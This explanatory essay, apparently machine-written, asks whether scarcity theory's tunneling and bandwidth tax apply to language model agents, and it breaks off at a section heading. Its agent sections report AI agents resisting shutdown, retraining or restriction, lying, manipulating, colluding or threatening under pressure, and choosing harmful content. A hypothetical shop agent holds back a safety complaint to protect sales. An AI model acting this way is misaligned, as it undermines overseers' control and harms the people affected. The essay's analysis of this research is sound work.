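# Whether Tunneling and the Bandwidth Tax Have a Mechanism in Language Model Agents

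## What are tunneling and the bandwidth tax, and what would match them in a model?

Scarcity theory, which comes from psychology and behavioral economics, describes how a shortage changes the way people think and decide. In *Scarcity*, a 2013 book for general readers, Mullainathan and Shafir define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need" and apply the idea to money, time, dieting and loneliness. The theory makes two main claims. The first, *tunneling*, is that people under scarcity focus on the shortage, so they handle it better but neglect other matters. The second, the *bandwidth tax*, is that preoccupation with a shortage lowers a person's general mental capacity, so they do worse even on unrelated tasks.

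Language model agents, which are language models that act in steps by using tools and reading the results as text, sometimes work under conditions that look like scarcity. Researchers have given agents a business to run or a target to reach, with removal as the penalty for failure, and many of the agents then break rules and neglect duties they would otherwise respect in order to reach the target. This behavior resembles tunneling, but it is harder to establish whether anything inside the model plays the role that attention and mental capacity play in the human account.

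### From a felt shortage to lost capacity

The human account is a chain of four links, and each can fail while the others hold.

Tunneling and the bandwidth tax begin when a person feels a shortage. That feeling matters more than how much money the person has. *Consequences of scarcity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that objectively wealthy people can experience scarcity when their needs exceed their means. By the same reasoning, the theory does not apply to someone on a low income who does not feel short of anything.

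Next, the shortage captures attention. In attentional capture, people attend to something without deciding to. Ordinary budgeting is different because a person who sits down to go through the bills is thinking about money on purpose and can stop. *Money in the Mental Lives of the Poor* (Shah, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) compares attentional capture to hearing one's own name across a noisy party. In one of its examples, a poor patient listening to a diagnosis is also working out the price of the medicine, though nobody has mentioned it. When the researchers asked people not to think about what driving cost them, lower-income participants reported more intrusive thoughts than higher-income ones.

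The third link, tunneling, has two halves: the person does better with the scarce resource, a benefit called the focus gain, and neglects other things. Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, dispute the best-known experimental evidence for both halves. They also object that scarcity theory has no clear rule for what lies inside the tunnel and what lies outside it, so a researcher can attribute any improvement to focus and any decline to neglect, and no result could count against the theory. This objection applies directly to models, so anyone testing one has to say beforehand which tasks belong to the shortage.

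The bandwidth tax reduces how much of a person's mental capacity is available, not the capacity itself. Mullainathan and Shafir compare the mind to a laptop whose browser slows down because programs open in the background are using the processor. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) therefore looked for the loss on tasks that didn't involve money, such as puzzles about abstract shapes. They favor attentional capture as the cause because bodily signs of stress did not account for the drop they measured.

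An example shows why the last two links are separate claims. A father is four days from payday and the rent is due. At the supermarket he compares prices by weight and notices that the cashier has charged him twice for the bread. He does not notice an email from his daughter's school, and the deadline for a free trip passes that afternoon. This is tunneling, because his attention went to money, where it did some good, and not to the email. Nothing here suggests that he is thinking less well than usual, and he might have dealt with the email competently if he had opened it.

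That evening he helps his daughter with fractions. He is trying, but he makes mistakes that he would not make the week after payday. The bandwidth tax is this drop in how well he does a task he has not overlooked.

Tunneling and the bandwidth tax could each occur without the other. According to Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor*, extra mental load harms performance on every task, whereas tunneling improves performance on tasks that require spotting cues about the shortage and harms it on others. A loss of capacity alone should therefore make the father worse at checking the receipt, while tunneling alone should make him better at it. In the full theory both happen at once, so his checking could get better or worse depending on which effect is larger. That makes the theory awkward to test using only tasks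 that involve the shortage.

Even proponents sometimes conflate tunneling with the bandwidth tax. Mani and colleagues introduce the tax, a loss of capacity, with the example of an air traffic controller who concentrates on a possible collision and is prone to neglect the other planes. Strictly speaking, this example illustrates tunneling, because the controller misses the other planes by looking elsewhere and might well handle them correctly after glancing at the right part of the screen.

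### What a language model has to work with

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model can read at each step, up to a fixed limit. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on agents in software development, concludes that information missing from the context effectively doesn't exist for the agent.

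An agent's context usually opens with a system prompt, in which the developer or operator sets out the agent's role and rules. The rest includes the user's messages, the agent's own output, and the results of its tools, such as a bank balance or the text of an email. Many models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before answering. The trace goes into the context too, so the model can build on it.

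Most current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw on earlier tokens. Many small components called attention heads perform this operation in parallel. For the token it is processing, each head assigns every earlier token an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head then blends information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The shared name is not evidence that this operation behaves like human attention.

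A model starts each call with only its weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the text it receives. Software may store intermediate results to save time, but the model computed them from the same text. If an agent appears to remember last week's losses, a program has included a record of them in the text it receives.

This changes the human chain at both ends. The father keeps thinking about the rent as he goes from the supermarket to the kitchen table, but a shortage cannot preoccupy a model during a call whose context contains no trace of it. A bandwidth tax, if models have one, must therefore arise within a single context that contains both text about the shortage and the unrelated task. At the other end, a shortage of money reaches the model only as a description, so a false description in the prompt has the same effect as a true one. Limits on the model's own tokens are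 an exception, because they can cut an answer short whether or not any text mentions them.

### An agent that must earn its keep

Suppose the owner of an online shop for secondhand toys puts an agent in charge of it. According to the system prompt, the owner will shut the agent down unless the shop earns $5,000 by the end of the month. The prompt also requires the agent to forward any report of a dangerous toy, which brings in no money. Occasionally, the owner sends the agent a task unrelated to the shop, such as checking a lease for contradictory dates.

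Several experiments come close to this. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a financial agent that was warned in its system prompt that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each ran a vending machine business in a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and owed $2 a day in fees, and the simulation terminated any agent that went ten days in a row without paying.

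The condition need not be fictional, either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers agents that hold funds and pay for their own operation, and gives the point at which one becomes self-funding:

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The first cost matters here because it covers the tokens the model reads and writes. Longer reasoning uses up the money that this kind of agent is short of, so the agent could cut its reasoning to save money even if its capacity has not fallen.

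Now suppose that halfway through the month the toy shop has taken in 1,900 dollars. The agent carefully rewrites every listing, but it fails to forward a complaint about a toy with a loose magnet and overlooks a contradiction in the lease. On the surface, this resembles the father's week.

### What a counterpart must show

To count as the same mechanism, the agent's lapses would have to meet four conditions.

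To match them, a model must have a limited resource inside it. *The Economics of Attention* defines attention as the selective allocation of "a scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks to the exclusion of others. A resource is rivalrous when one use of it leaves less for the next. The human theory has two resources, the money that runs short and the mental capacity that suffers as a result. The model needs a counterpart to the mental capacity, so the 5,000 dollars in the toy shop does not qualify. The obvious candidates are attention weights, room in the context and the length of the reasoning trace. *The Economics of Attention* also requires that the agent have the potential to control where the resource goes. This is hard to transfer because it is unclear what would count as control in a model. A looser match, a resource that tasks compete for, is probably the most that anyone can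 test.

Urgent content must also use more of that resource than calm content would. Any paragraph takes up room in the context, so the shutdown warning must use more than its length accounts for. This is why it matters to have a length-matched control, which is a comparison prompt with as much added text but no threat.

The agent must then also do worse on other tasks. To match tunneling, it must handle things like the magnet complaint worse while focusing better on sales. To match the bandwidth tax, it must handle the lease worse.

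Finally, the pull on attention must cause the worse performance elsewhere. A single sentence in a system prompt could make attention heads attend more to money and also make the agent handle complaints less carefully, without the first effect causing the second. Researchers can test for causation by weakening the pull without changing the text, for instance by steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations), and seeing whether performance improves.

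Behavior alone is evidence only about the third condition, and the more careful studies of agents under pressure do not claim otherwise. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated human hands an agent a decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues define this self-preservation entirely by what the agent does and make no claim about intent. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes a pressure that builds up as an agent pursues its goal under constraints, and states explicitly that this pressure does not correspond to a psychological state in the model. In the vending simulation, Li and colleagues found that low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds of an email containing a lie, manipulation, collusion or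 a threat. They present this only as an association, which could arise because low stock crowded out other considerations or because it made lying more useful.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is the study most similar to the toy shop, though the similarity is superficial. In each round, ten models invested in internet memes by choosing one meme and one online community, and they earned karma, a score based on upvotes. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to reach a karma target or leave the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 14.83 percentage points.

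These results appear to show both halves of tunneling. Under pressure, all ten models matched memes to communities more accurately, which resembles a focus gain. Several also mentioned harm less often. GPT-5.1 named a harm or risk in all of its harmful choices without the pressure, but in only 43% of them with it. Sakib and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pressure changed the models' goals and left their perception intact. When shown 92 memes outside the market, models called 81 harmful, but in the market under pressure they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. The models could therefore recognize harm, but because the comparison removes both the market and the pressure, it does not establish which of them reduced the acknowledgment. The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret, because the models chose different memes under pressure. Sakib and colleagues also warn that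 a model may produce its stated reasoning after making its choice.

### Four rival explanations

Results like these admit at least four explanations. More than one may be true of the same agent.

The first explanation is a real capacity limit. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each token it produces, and the attention weights in each head add up to 1, so a larger share for one token means a smaller share for the rest. If text about an imminent shutdown takes up much of this capacity, less is left for the lease, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. On this view, the toy shop agent would miss the contradictory dates even if the owner had said that the lease mattered more than the sales. It would make more errors on a more difficult lease. It would also fail to register the magnet complaint, with no sign that it had considered the complaint and set it aside. Of the four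 explanations, only this one would make the human account literally true of a model.

A learned imitation of how people behave under pressure would look much the same from outside. Language models learn from human writing, in which people facing ruin forget appointments, snap at customers and cut corners. A model may reproduce this behavior when a prompt casts it as a shopkeeper facing ruin. Imitated lapses are no less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues cite the argument that an agent merely playing a character with a survival instinct can cause real harm once it has tools. If this explanation is right, the toy shop agent's lapses should depend on how the prompt describes the situation and the agent's character. A prompt full of dread should produce more lapses than a dry contractual clause with the same terms, and an agent cast as someone who stays calm in a crisis should have fewer.

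Imitation is a hard rival explanation to rule out because it can also reproduce the bandwidth tax. A model writing as a desperate character could misread a lease as that character would, even with capacity to spare. It could even reproduce findings that are false of people, if enough authors have described them as true. Sakib and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version, in which dramatic language triggers the imitation. Threatening language without an elimination rule changed the rate of harmful choices by −3.0 points (95% interval −10.1 to +3.0), while an elimination rule in calm language raised it by 9.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 17.3). The increase therefore did not depend on dramatic language, though a calmly worded rule can still prompt a model to imitate a familiar story.

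According to the incentive explanation, the agent is responding to what its owner told it, that its survival depends on one number, and its attention and capacity are working normally. Zhang and colleagues argue that the incentive for self-preservation comes from the objective and requires no survival instinct. They rely on a proof by Turner and colleagues that, where shutdown is a final state, most reward functions make avoiding it the best policy on average, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome. The toy shop agent would then hold back the magnet complaint because a recall would reduce sales, and skim the lease because the lease earns nothing. It should do both jobs properly as soon as the owner makes them count toward its survival.

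tho Pesch and colleagues draw a parallel distinction for people. Scarcity might give a person a new mindset toward the same task, or it might simply change the task. A diner with 20 dollars has to add up the prices on the menu and a diner with 200 does not, so the first looks at prices more. No tunnel is needed to explain that.

MemeEconomy supports the incentive explanation. The elimination rule had the clearest effect of any part of the prompt, and the shift was present from the first round, before losses could accumulate in the context. But the payoffs fit that explanation badly. If *b* is a meme's base score, a harmless meme in the right community earned 6*b*. A harmful one earned 6*b* with probability 0.7 and lost 4*b* with probability 0.3, for an expected 3*b*. In all 98 events, the best harmful option had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one. An agent that needs a set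 sum may have reason to accept a lower expected payoff for a chance at a much larger one, but the harmful memes offered little extra. By the published figures, the best harmful meme earned about 5,700 karma when it stayed up, against 5,425 for the best harmless one. Harmful choices also did not fall when the researchers raised the chance of removal to 50% and told the models so.

A strict version of the incentive explanation, in which agents work out what is rewarded, is therefore hard to defend for this case. Sakib and colleagues prefer a looser version, in which the models start with a belief that edgy content is rewarded and rely on it when survival is at stake. This version fits the results better and is also harder to refute.

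Prompt sensitivity is the least interesting explanation, but every experiment has to rule it out. A model's output changes with the wording, format and length of its prompt, whatever the prompt is about. Adding a shutdown warning to the toy shop's system prompt changes all three at once. If prompt sensitivity fully explains the warning's effect, an equally long paragraph about the shop's history should disrupt the lease check just as often, and rewording the threat may change the results as much as removing it. Prompt sensitivity also gives no reason to expect the warning to improve sales.

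Some of the MemeEconomy results look like this. In one set of runs, a karma target with an elimination rule raised harmful choices by 16.7 points for GPT-5.1 and 36.5 points for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers added a history of losses, which should have increased the pressure, the effect fell to −2.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.5 for Qwen3-32B, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 34.6. None of the other explanations predicts that pattern, but with so few models it may be noise. Zhang and colleagues note similar disagreement between earlier studies. In one, a threat of deletion raised covert scheming in one model under one modified prompt, while in another, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on rule-breaking.

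Their own benchmark varied one pressure at a time within the same scenarios. Across 15 models, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12% when the agent faced restriction instead of deletion. Sensitivity to wording does not easily explain a drop that large, but the result does not distinguish between the other three explanations.

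## How well does the account hold for people?

The experimental case for scarcity theory began with two papers in *Science*, one from 2012 on tunneling and one from 2013 on the bandwidth tax. The effects in both were large. Researchers have since repeated many of the experiments, often with bigger samples, and confirmed much of the behavior but little of the explanation.

### Poor and rich players

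In the 2012 paper, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir randomly assigned people to be poor or rich in games and watched how they played. Their best-known experiment used a slingshot game called Angry Blueberries. Poor players had 30 shots, or three per level, and rich players had 150, or fifteen per level. Some players could exceed their allowance for a level, but each extra shot reduced their total by two. Other experiments made time scarce in a trivia game, or guesses scarce in a word puzzle. Because the budgets were random, the two groups should not have differed in schooling or health, as poor and rich people outside the laboratory often do.

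The results fitted the theory closely. Poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot, which suggested that they were more focused. They also borrowed a much larger share of their shots and did worse than poor players who could not borrow, which suggested that they were neglecting the later levels. In one version of the trivia game, some players could see the next question in advance, and this helped only rich players. After the word puzzle, poor players did worse on an unrelated test of attention, as would be expected if there were a bandwidth tax.

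Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce the word puzzle result in 2018. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir responded by repeating all five of their experiments, with 876 to 1,439 people in each (*An exercise in self-replication*, 2019). The table gives the averages from both rounds, with aiming times converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | 2012: poor / rich | 2019: poor / rich |
|---|---|---|
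| Correct answers on the attention test | 45.1 / 52.9 | 44.1 / 42.0 |
| Time spent aiming the first shot of a level | 3.2 s / 2.3 s | 3.3 s / 2.5 s |
| Points per shot, no borrowing allowed | 2.31 / 1.67 | 2.42 / 1.91 |
| Borrowed shots as a share of the budget | 24% / 2% | 20% / 3% |
| Benefit from seeing the next question, in standard deviations | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.15 |

The researchers counted nine of thirteen analyses as giving the same result, two as giving a much weaker one and two as failing. The findings on borrowing and slow aiming held up well, but the claims about how scarcity affects the rest of a person's thinking did not. On the attention test, poor players did slightly better than rich ones this time. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rich players may have been tired from working through many more puzzles. But rich players also had more guesses in the original experiment,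 and nobody recorded how long people played, so no one can check whether playing time differed between the two experiments.

The other failure matters more for tunneling. In 2012, on levels where poor players borrowed, those who had aimed for longer also borrowed more (r = 0.34). This correlation was the most direct sign that focus and neglect went together, but in 2019 it was −0.007. Seeing the next question also no longer gave rich players a statistically significant advantage.

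### How the game produces the same pattern

Pesch and colleagues argue that the behavior is real but has nothing to do with attention. They reanalyzed the data from 2012 and 2019 and found that the rules of the game Angry Blueberries produce the pattern without any change in how people think.

Each level starts with seven targets and every hit removes one, so later shots tend to earn fewer points. In the 2012 data, the first shot of a level earned 2.81 points on average, the third earned 1.80, and the fifteenth, which only rich players had, earned 0.69. Poor players who could not borrow had to stop after three shots, whereas rich players took 5.67 on average, and those later shots lowered their average points per shot. On the first three shots of each level, which both groups could take, poor players scored no better than rich ones. The 2012 sample was too small to establish that the groups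 were equal, but the 2019 sample was large enough. Poor players may have been concentrating or hesitating while they aimed, but it did not help them hit more targets.

The borrowing has a similar explanation. Poor players ran out of shots and got the option to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When they had the option, rich players always borrowed and poor players borrowed 69% of the time. Outside the game, someone who runs out of money every month has twelve occasions a year to take an expensive loan, compared with one for someone who runs out once. The first person may borrow more often over the year even if they are less likely to borrow each time.

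However, only 40% of the rich players faced the choice, and they may have been an unusual group. The researchers therefore ran a new version of the game in which all 174 players faced the same number of decisions. On each of the first ten levels, a player could give up shots to insure a separate store of points against a drought that had a 50% chance of destroying it. Eight of the ten offers were good value and two were scams. If scarcity made people neglect the future, poor players should have passed up more of the good offers. On average, they bought 4.74 of the eight and rich players bought 4.92, close enough to pass a statistical test of equality. Poor players also bought fewer of the scams.

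This experiment has weaknesses. A defender of the theory could reply that because participants had to give up shots for the insurance, it was among the things scarcity should make them focus on. The researchers also replaced their preregistered analysis with the 2012 method. Even so, after this paper, the experiments that made tunneling famous offer little support for either half of it.

Other studies give better evidence that scarcity makes people focus than that it makes them neglect other things. According to tho Pesch and colleagues, these studies have found that people under scarcity remember prices better and detect words about the scarce resource faster. None of them showed that the extra focus reduced attention to anything else. Shah and colleagues cite one eye-tracking study as direct evidence of neglect, but tho Pesch and colleagues disagree. In that study, people with a small budget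 looked longer at the prices on a menu and less at information about a discount. They were just as likely to ask for the discount, though, so it is hard to see what they had neglected. In another study, people were more likely just before payday to notice an unexpected event, such as a gorilla appearing in a video. If scarcity narrowed attention, they should have been less likely to notice it.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

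Mani and colleagues tested the bandwidth tax in two settings. At a mall in New Jersey, they asked shoppers to think about a money problem, such as a car repair, and then gave them two tests. One was Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles about abstract shapes. The other measured cognitive control by having people press the key on the opposite side from the one that came naturally. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but when it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did much worse and the richer ones were unaffected. The effect was about 0.9 standard deviations.

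Further experiments at the mall addressed some obvious objections. Problems that used the same large numbers but did not involve money produced no such gap, so fear of arithmetic was not the cause. Paying 25 cents for each correct answer did not close the gap, and poorer shoppers earned 18% less than richer ones. The gap also remained when people finished the money problem before starting the tests.

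Of the human studies, these are the most similar to putting a shutdown warning in an agent's prompt and then asking it to check a lease. The researchers changed only a few words about money and gave participants a task unrelated to those words.

The second setting was rural Tamil Nadu in India, where sugarcane farmers receive most of their income once a year, at harvest. Mani and colleagues tested 464 farmers before and after the harvest. Before it, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterward. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 of ten Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. On a test of cognitive control, their average time fell from 146 seconds to 131, and their average number of errors fell from 5.93 to 5.16.

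The farmers' scores could have changed between the two tests for reasons other than money. The sugar mills staggered the harvest dates, so the same month fell before the harvest for some farmers and after it for others. This let the researchers rule out festivals and weather. Of the 464 farmers, 316 had already cut their cane at the first test but were still waiting for payment. They improved about as much as the full sample once they were paid, so the physical work of harvesting did not explain the change. To check whether practice did, the researchers also tested 100 farmers for the first time after the harvest, and these farmers did about as well on the puzzles as those who had seen them before. Mani and colleagues put the overall effect at about 13 IQ points, which is comparable to losing a night's sleep.

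### What the pooled studies add

Nobody has reliably reproduced an effect of that size. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, describe harvest studies in Zambia and Uganda that found the effect and one in Brazil that did not. They left one of the Ugandan estimates, 3.76 standard deviations, out of their main analysis because they considered it unrealistic. A study of American workers before and after payday found no effect.

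Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report different figures because they address different questions. Both use Hedges's g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, a g of 1 would be 15 points.

de Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, asked whether people with less money do worse on cognitive tests, whatever the reason. They combined 256 results covering 111,852 people, most of them from studies that compared poorer and richer people without changing anyone's finances. The gap was −0.43, or about 6 IQ points. Among results that took education into account, it shrank to −0.15 (95% interval −0.30 to −0.00), or about 2 points.

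Education therefore accounts for about 60% of the gap, and that portion is not a bandwidth tax. Poverty can cut someone's schooling short and lower their test scores thirty years later, even if they aren't worried about money on the day of the test. The remaining −0.15 might not be a bandwidth tax either, because poor people also tend to have worse health and more stress. The gap was larger for severe scarcity than for moderate scarcity, and larger for lifelong scarcity than for scarcity in childhood alone. De Almeida and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more easily.

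Szecsi and colleagues tested a narrower claim that the theory depends on, that a change in someone's money changes how well they think. They included only experiments and natural experiments with real money, which left 14 studies with 30,341 participants. These designs largely rule out education as an explanation, because a windfall does not change how long an adult went to school. The estimated improvement in performance from having more money was 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.18), or about one IQ point. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was 1.35, within the range of one third to 3 that Szecsi and colleagues treat as inconclusive.

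They also found moderate evidence that small studies gave inflated results, a common symptom of publication bias. The figure of 0.06 already averages over statistical models that correct for this. The problem was worst among the harvest studies, which disagreed so widely that their average was close to useless (−0.03, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.40). Studies of unconditional cash gifts gave the best evidence for an effect, at 0.08, but that evidence held up in only three of twelve alternative analyses. Studies around payday gave moderate evidence against an effect.

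Some results in the two meta-analyses fit poorly with a general tax. If worries about money take up mental capacity, the loss should be greatest on tasks that require people to hold several things in mind. De Almeida and colleagues did not find a larger gap on tasks that depend heavily on working memory than on tasks that hardly use it. Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence that money has no effect on memory, including working memory. Their estimate for executive functions, such as suppressing an impulse, was higher, at 0.11, but inconclusive.

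The narrower meta-analysis included only experiments with real money, so it left out ones like the mall experiment, where people only imagined a large bill. Szecsi and colleagues ran a separate experiment that bears on those. They gave 4,280 people in Hungary a word association task with either neutral or scarcity-related words, then a test of sustained attention. The scarcity words did not harm poorer people's performance more than richer people's (d = 0.015, p = 0.782), and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.14. A few words are a milder reminder than a $1,500 repair bill, so this does not overturn the mall result, but it makes it unlikely that a mere mention of scarcity is enough to produce the effect.

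### Feeling short and having little

Defenders of the theory can reply that most of these studies measured or changed how much money people had, while the theory is about feeling short of it. A payment someone has expected for weeks may not change that feeling.

Kalil and Koechlin (2026), in *Does Scarcity Tax Parents' Minds?*, measured income and the feeling of not having enough money separately in a survey of 1,932 parents of kindergartners in Chicago, nearly all of them mothers. Parents who said they did not have enough to make ends meet rated their own attention 0.30 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. Income had no clear relationship with attention in the same analysis.

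The survey also compared attention with self-control. Parents reported what had stopped them from reading to their child in the past week, such as being too tired or too busy. Those who rated their attention one standard deviation higher were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to report each obstacle. To measure self-control, Kalil and Koechlin gave parents real choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one a month later, and looked for those who were impatient only when the smaller payment was immediate. This impatience was unrelated to the obstacles parents reported, and was associated with low income rather than with a feeling of scarcity.

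These results favor the theory's account of where the process starts, but they are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. A parent who is having a bad month may give gloomier answers about money, concentration and reading. Adjusting for depression only partly addresses this problem. The choice between payments also measures a fairly stable preference and could miss a momentary lapse of self-control. Attention was related to the obstacles in every income group, so it may matter to all parents regardless of income.

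Huang and Zhu (2026), in *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, found a less selective pattern among 468 rural residents of Yunnan, China. People who felt more financial scarcity rated themselves lower on planning, attention and self-control. The survey used only five questions to measure all three, one of them about attention. The scarcity scale also included the statement "I do not take future expenses into account," which comes close to measuring planning. In both surveys, people who felt short of money reported more trouble concentrating, but these results don't settle whether scarcity affects attention in particular.

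### What can carry over to machines

People who feel short of money seem to think about it more, and they pay closer attention to prices. These are the best-supported parts of the theory. The matching prediction for agents, that one with a sales target in its prompt will attend to sales, is also the least surprising. The evidence is much weaker that this attention makes people better at handling the shortage, and weaker still that it makes them overlook other things. The bandwidth tax may exist, but the best estimate from real changes in people's finances is so small that the true effect could be zero.

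The interesting predictions about the toy shop agent are that it will miss the magnet complaint and make mistakes on the lease. These depend on neglect and the bandwidth tax, the two parts of the theory with the least support in people. An argument by analogy cannot make a claim about machines more certain than the same claim about people. If the toy shop prediction relies on several doubtful steps, it is less certain than any one of them.

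The human effect is also so small that the analogy would be hard to test. If an agent's performance fell by as little as 0.06 standard deviations, a researcher would need roughly 4,400 lease checks with the shutdown warning and 4,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Finding no effect in a smaller experiment would therefore be weak evidence against the analogy. A large drop would not confirm it either, because the pooled human results give no reason to expect one, and a cause peculiar to language models would be at least as likely. Transformers could still have trouble with urgent text even if people do not, but the evidence would have to come from experiments on transformers.

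The research on people is more useful as a guide to designing experiments. An agent short of money may have more chances to gain by cutting corners, just as poor players had more chances to borrow. In the toy shop, a researcher should therefore measure the share of safety complaints that the agent fails to forward, and give the struggling and comfortable shops the same complaints.

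## Can an urgent goal use up a transformer's attention?

Attention weights are the most literal candidate for a scarce resource inside a model, because each attention head's weights sum to 1 across the tokens it reads. Experiments have shown that adding neutral text spreads a head's weights more thinly, and that manually increasing the weight on a passage changes a model's behavior. These experiments did not test whether urgent text receives extra weight.

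### How a head divides its weight

For the current token, a head computes a score for every token it can read, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)], where sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here *n* is the number of tokens the head can read, aᵢ is the weight of token *i*, and sᵢ is its score. To score token *i*, the head compares a query *q*, derived from the current token, with a key kᵢ, derived from token *i*. Both are lists of *d* numbers. The dot product q · kᵢ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the query and the key match. Dividing by √d keeps scores from growing just because the lists are long.

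The function exp(s) raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power *s*, so a token whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The bottom of the fraction is the sum of exp(s) over all *n* tokens, so the weights sum to 1. The head's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where the value vᵢ is a third list of numbers that holds the information token *i* passes on.

Suppose the toy shop agent is checking the lease, and one head has to find the token that gives the end date. Neutral tokens score 0.

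| Other tokens the head can read | Score of the date | Weight of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 120 neutral | 5 | 0.55 |
| 100 neutral, 20 urgent with a score of 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 neutral | 5 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 neutral | 12 | 0.94 |
| 100 neutral, 20 urgent with a score of 5 | 12 | 0.98 |

When 20 of the 120 tokens belong to a shutdown warning and score as highly as the date, the date's attention weight falls from 0.55 to 0.05 and the warning receives 0.92. The context is the same length as before, so the warning's scores account for the whole loss. This resembles attentional capture. With 10,000 neutral tokens, each token scores well below the date, but together they receive nearly all the weight. This is context crowding, which any text of that length would cause.

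If the head learns to give the date a score of 12, the date gets nearly all the weight in both situations. The formula therefore allows an urgent passage to crowd out a lease, but whether this happens depends on how high a score the head learned in training to give a warning while the model is reading a lease.

Crowding is the better understood of the two. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a token's weight falls in proportion to 1/*n* if the scores stay fixed, but its score's lead over the others only has to grow with the logarithm of *n* to prevent this. In the example, a score of 9.4 would bring the date's weight back to 0.55 among 10,000 tokens. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) describe the common remedy of multiplying all the scores by a factor that increases with context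 length.

This remedy would not stop an urgent passage from capturing attention. Multiplying every score by 2.4 raises the date from 5 to 12 and leaves the neutral tokens at 0, but it also raises the warning's 20 tokens to 12. The date is then tied with them for the highest score, so its weight cannot exceed 1/21, or 0.048. In Hayase and Karakida's general result, the scaling a head needs depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest one. A model could therefore handle long documents well and still have its attention captured by an urgent passage.

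Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to pick out the document that answered a query from 256 documents in its context, then tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000. In the layer where the model began to settle on an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. The total output shrank by only about 36%, because other documents contributed more. Many of these were near misses, chosen for their similarity to a query, so they competed through apparent relevance rather than urgency. Retraining with scores that scaled with length raised the success rate at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%.

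### Where the resemblance to human attention fails

The father in the earlier example may be worn out by evening after worrying about the rent all day. An attention head has no supply of weight to use up, because it computes its weights afresh for every token. A head that puts 0.92 on the warning at one token can put almost nothing there at the next. To damage the lease check, the warning would have to take most of the weight again at each token where the lease matters.

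A model also has many heads working in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024. In the retrieval model, with 5,000 documents in the context, at least one head in the key layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the heads' combined ranking did so for only 6%. So information that one head has lost can survive in another, although it may not reach the answer.

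A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head, and trained models often put a large share on the first token of the context. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it receives a lot of weight but passes on little information. If the shutdown warning takes weight from a sink, the lease keeps its weight. More attention to one token always means less for others, but the loss may fall on tokens that the task does not need.

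Even a loss of weight on the lease itself may not matter much, because a token's contribution to a head's output also depends on the size of the value vector that the weight multiplies (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens with low weights can have much larger value vectors than tokens with high weights. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a token with a weight of 1 and a vector of length 1. In the lease example, the date has the same weight as each of the 20 warning tokens. If its value vector were 20 times as long as each of theirs, it would contribute as much as the whole warning.

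Later layers can amplify or cancel what a head contributes. High attention weights on the shutdown warning are therefore weak evidence that the warning affected the lease check. Better evidence comes from changing those weights and seeing how the output changes.

### Changing the weights by hand

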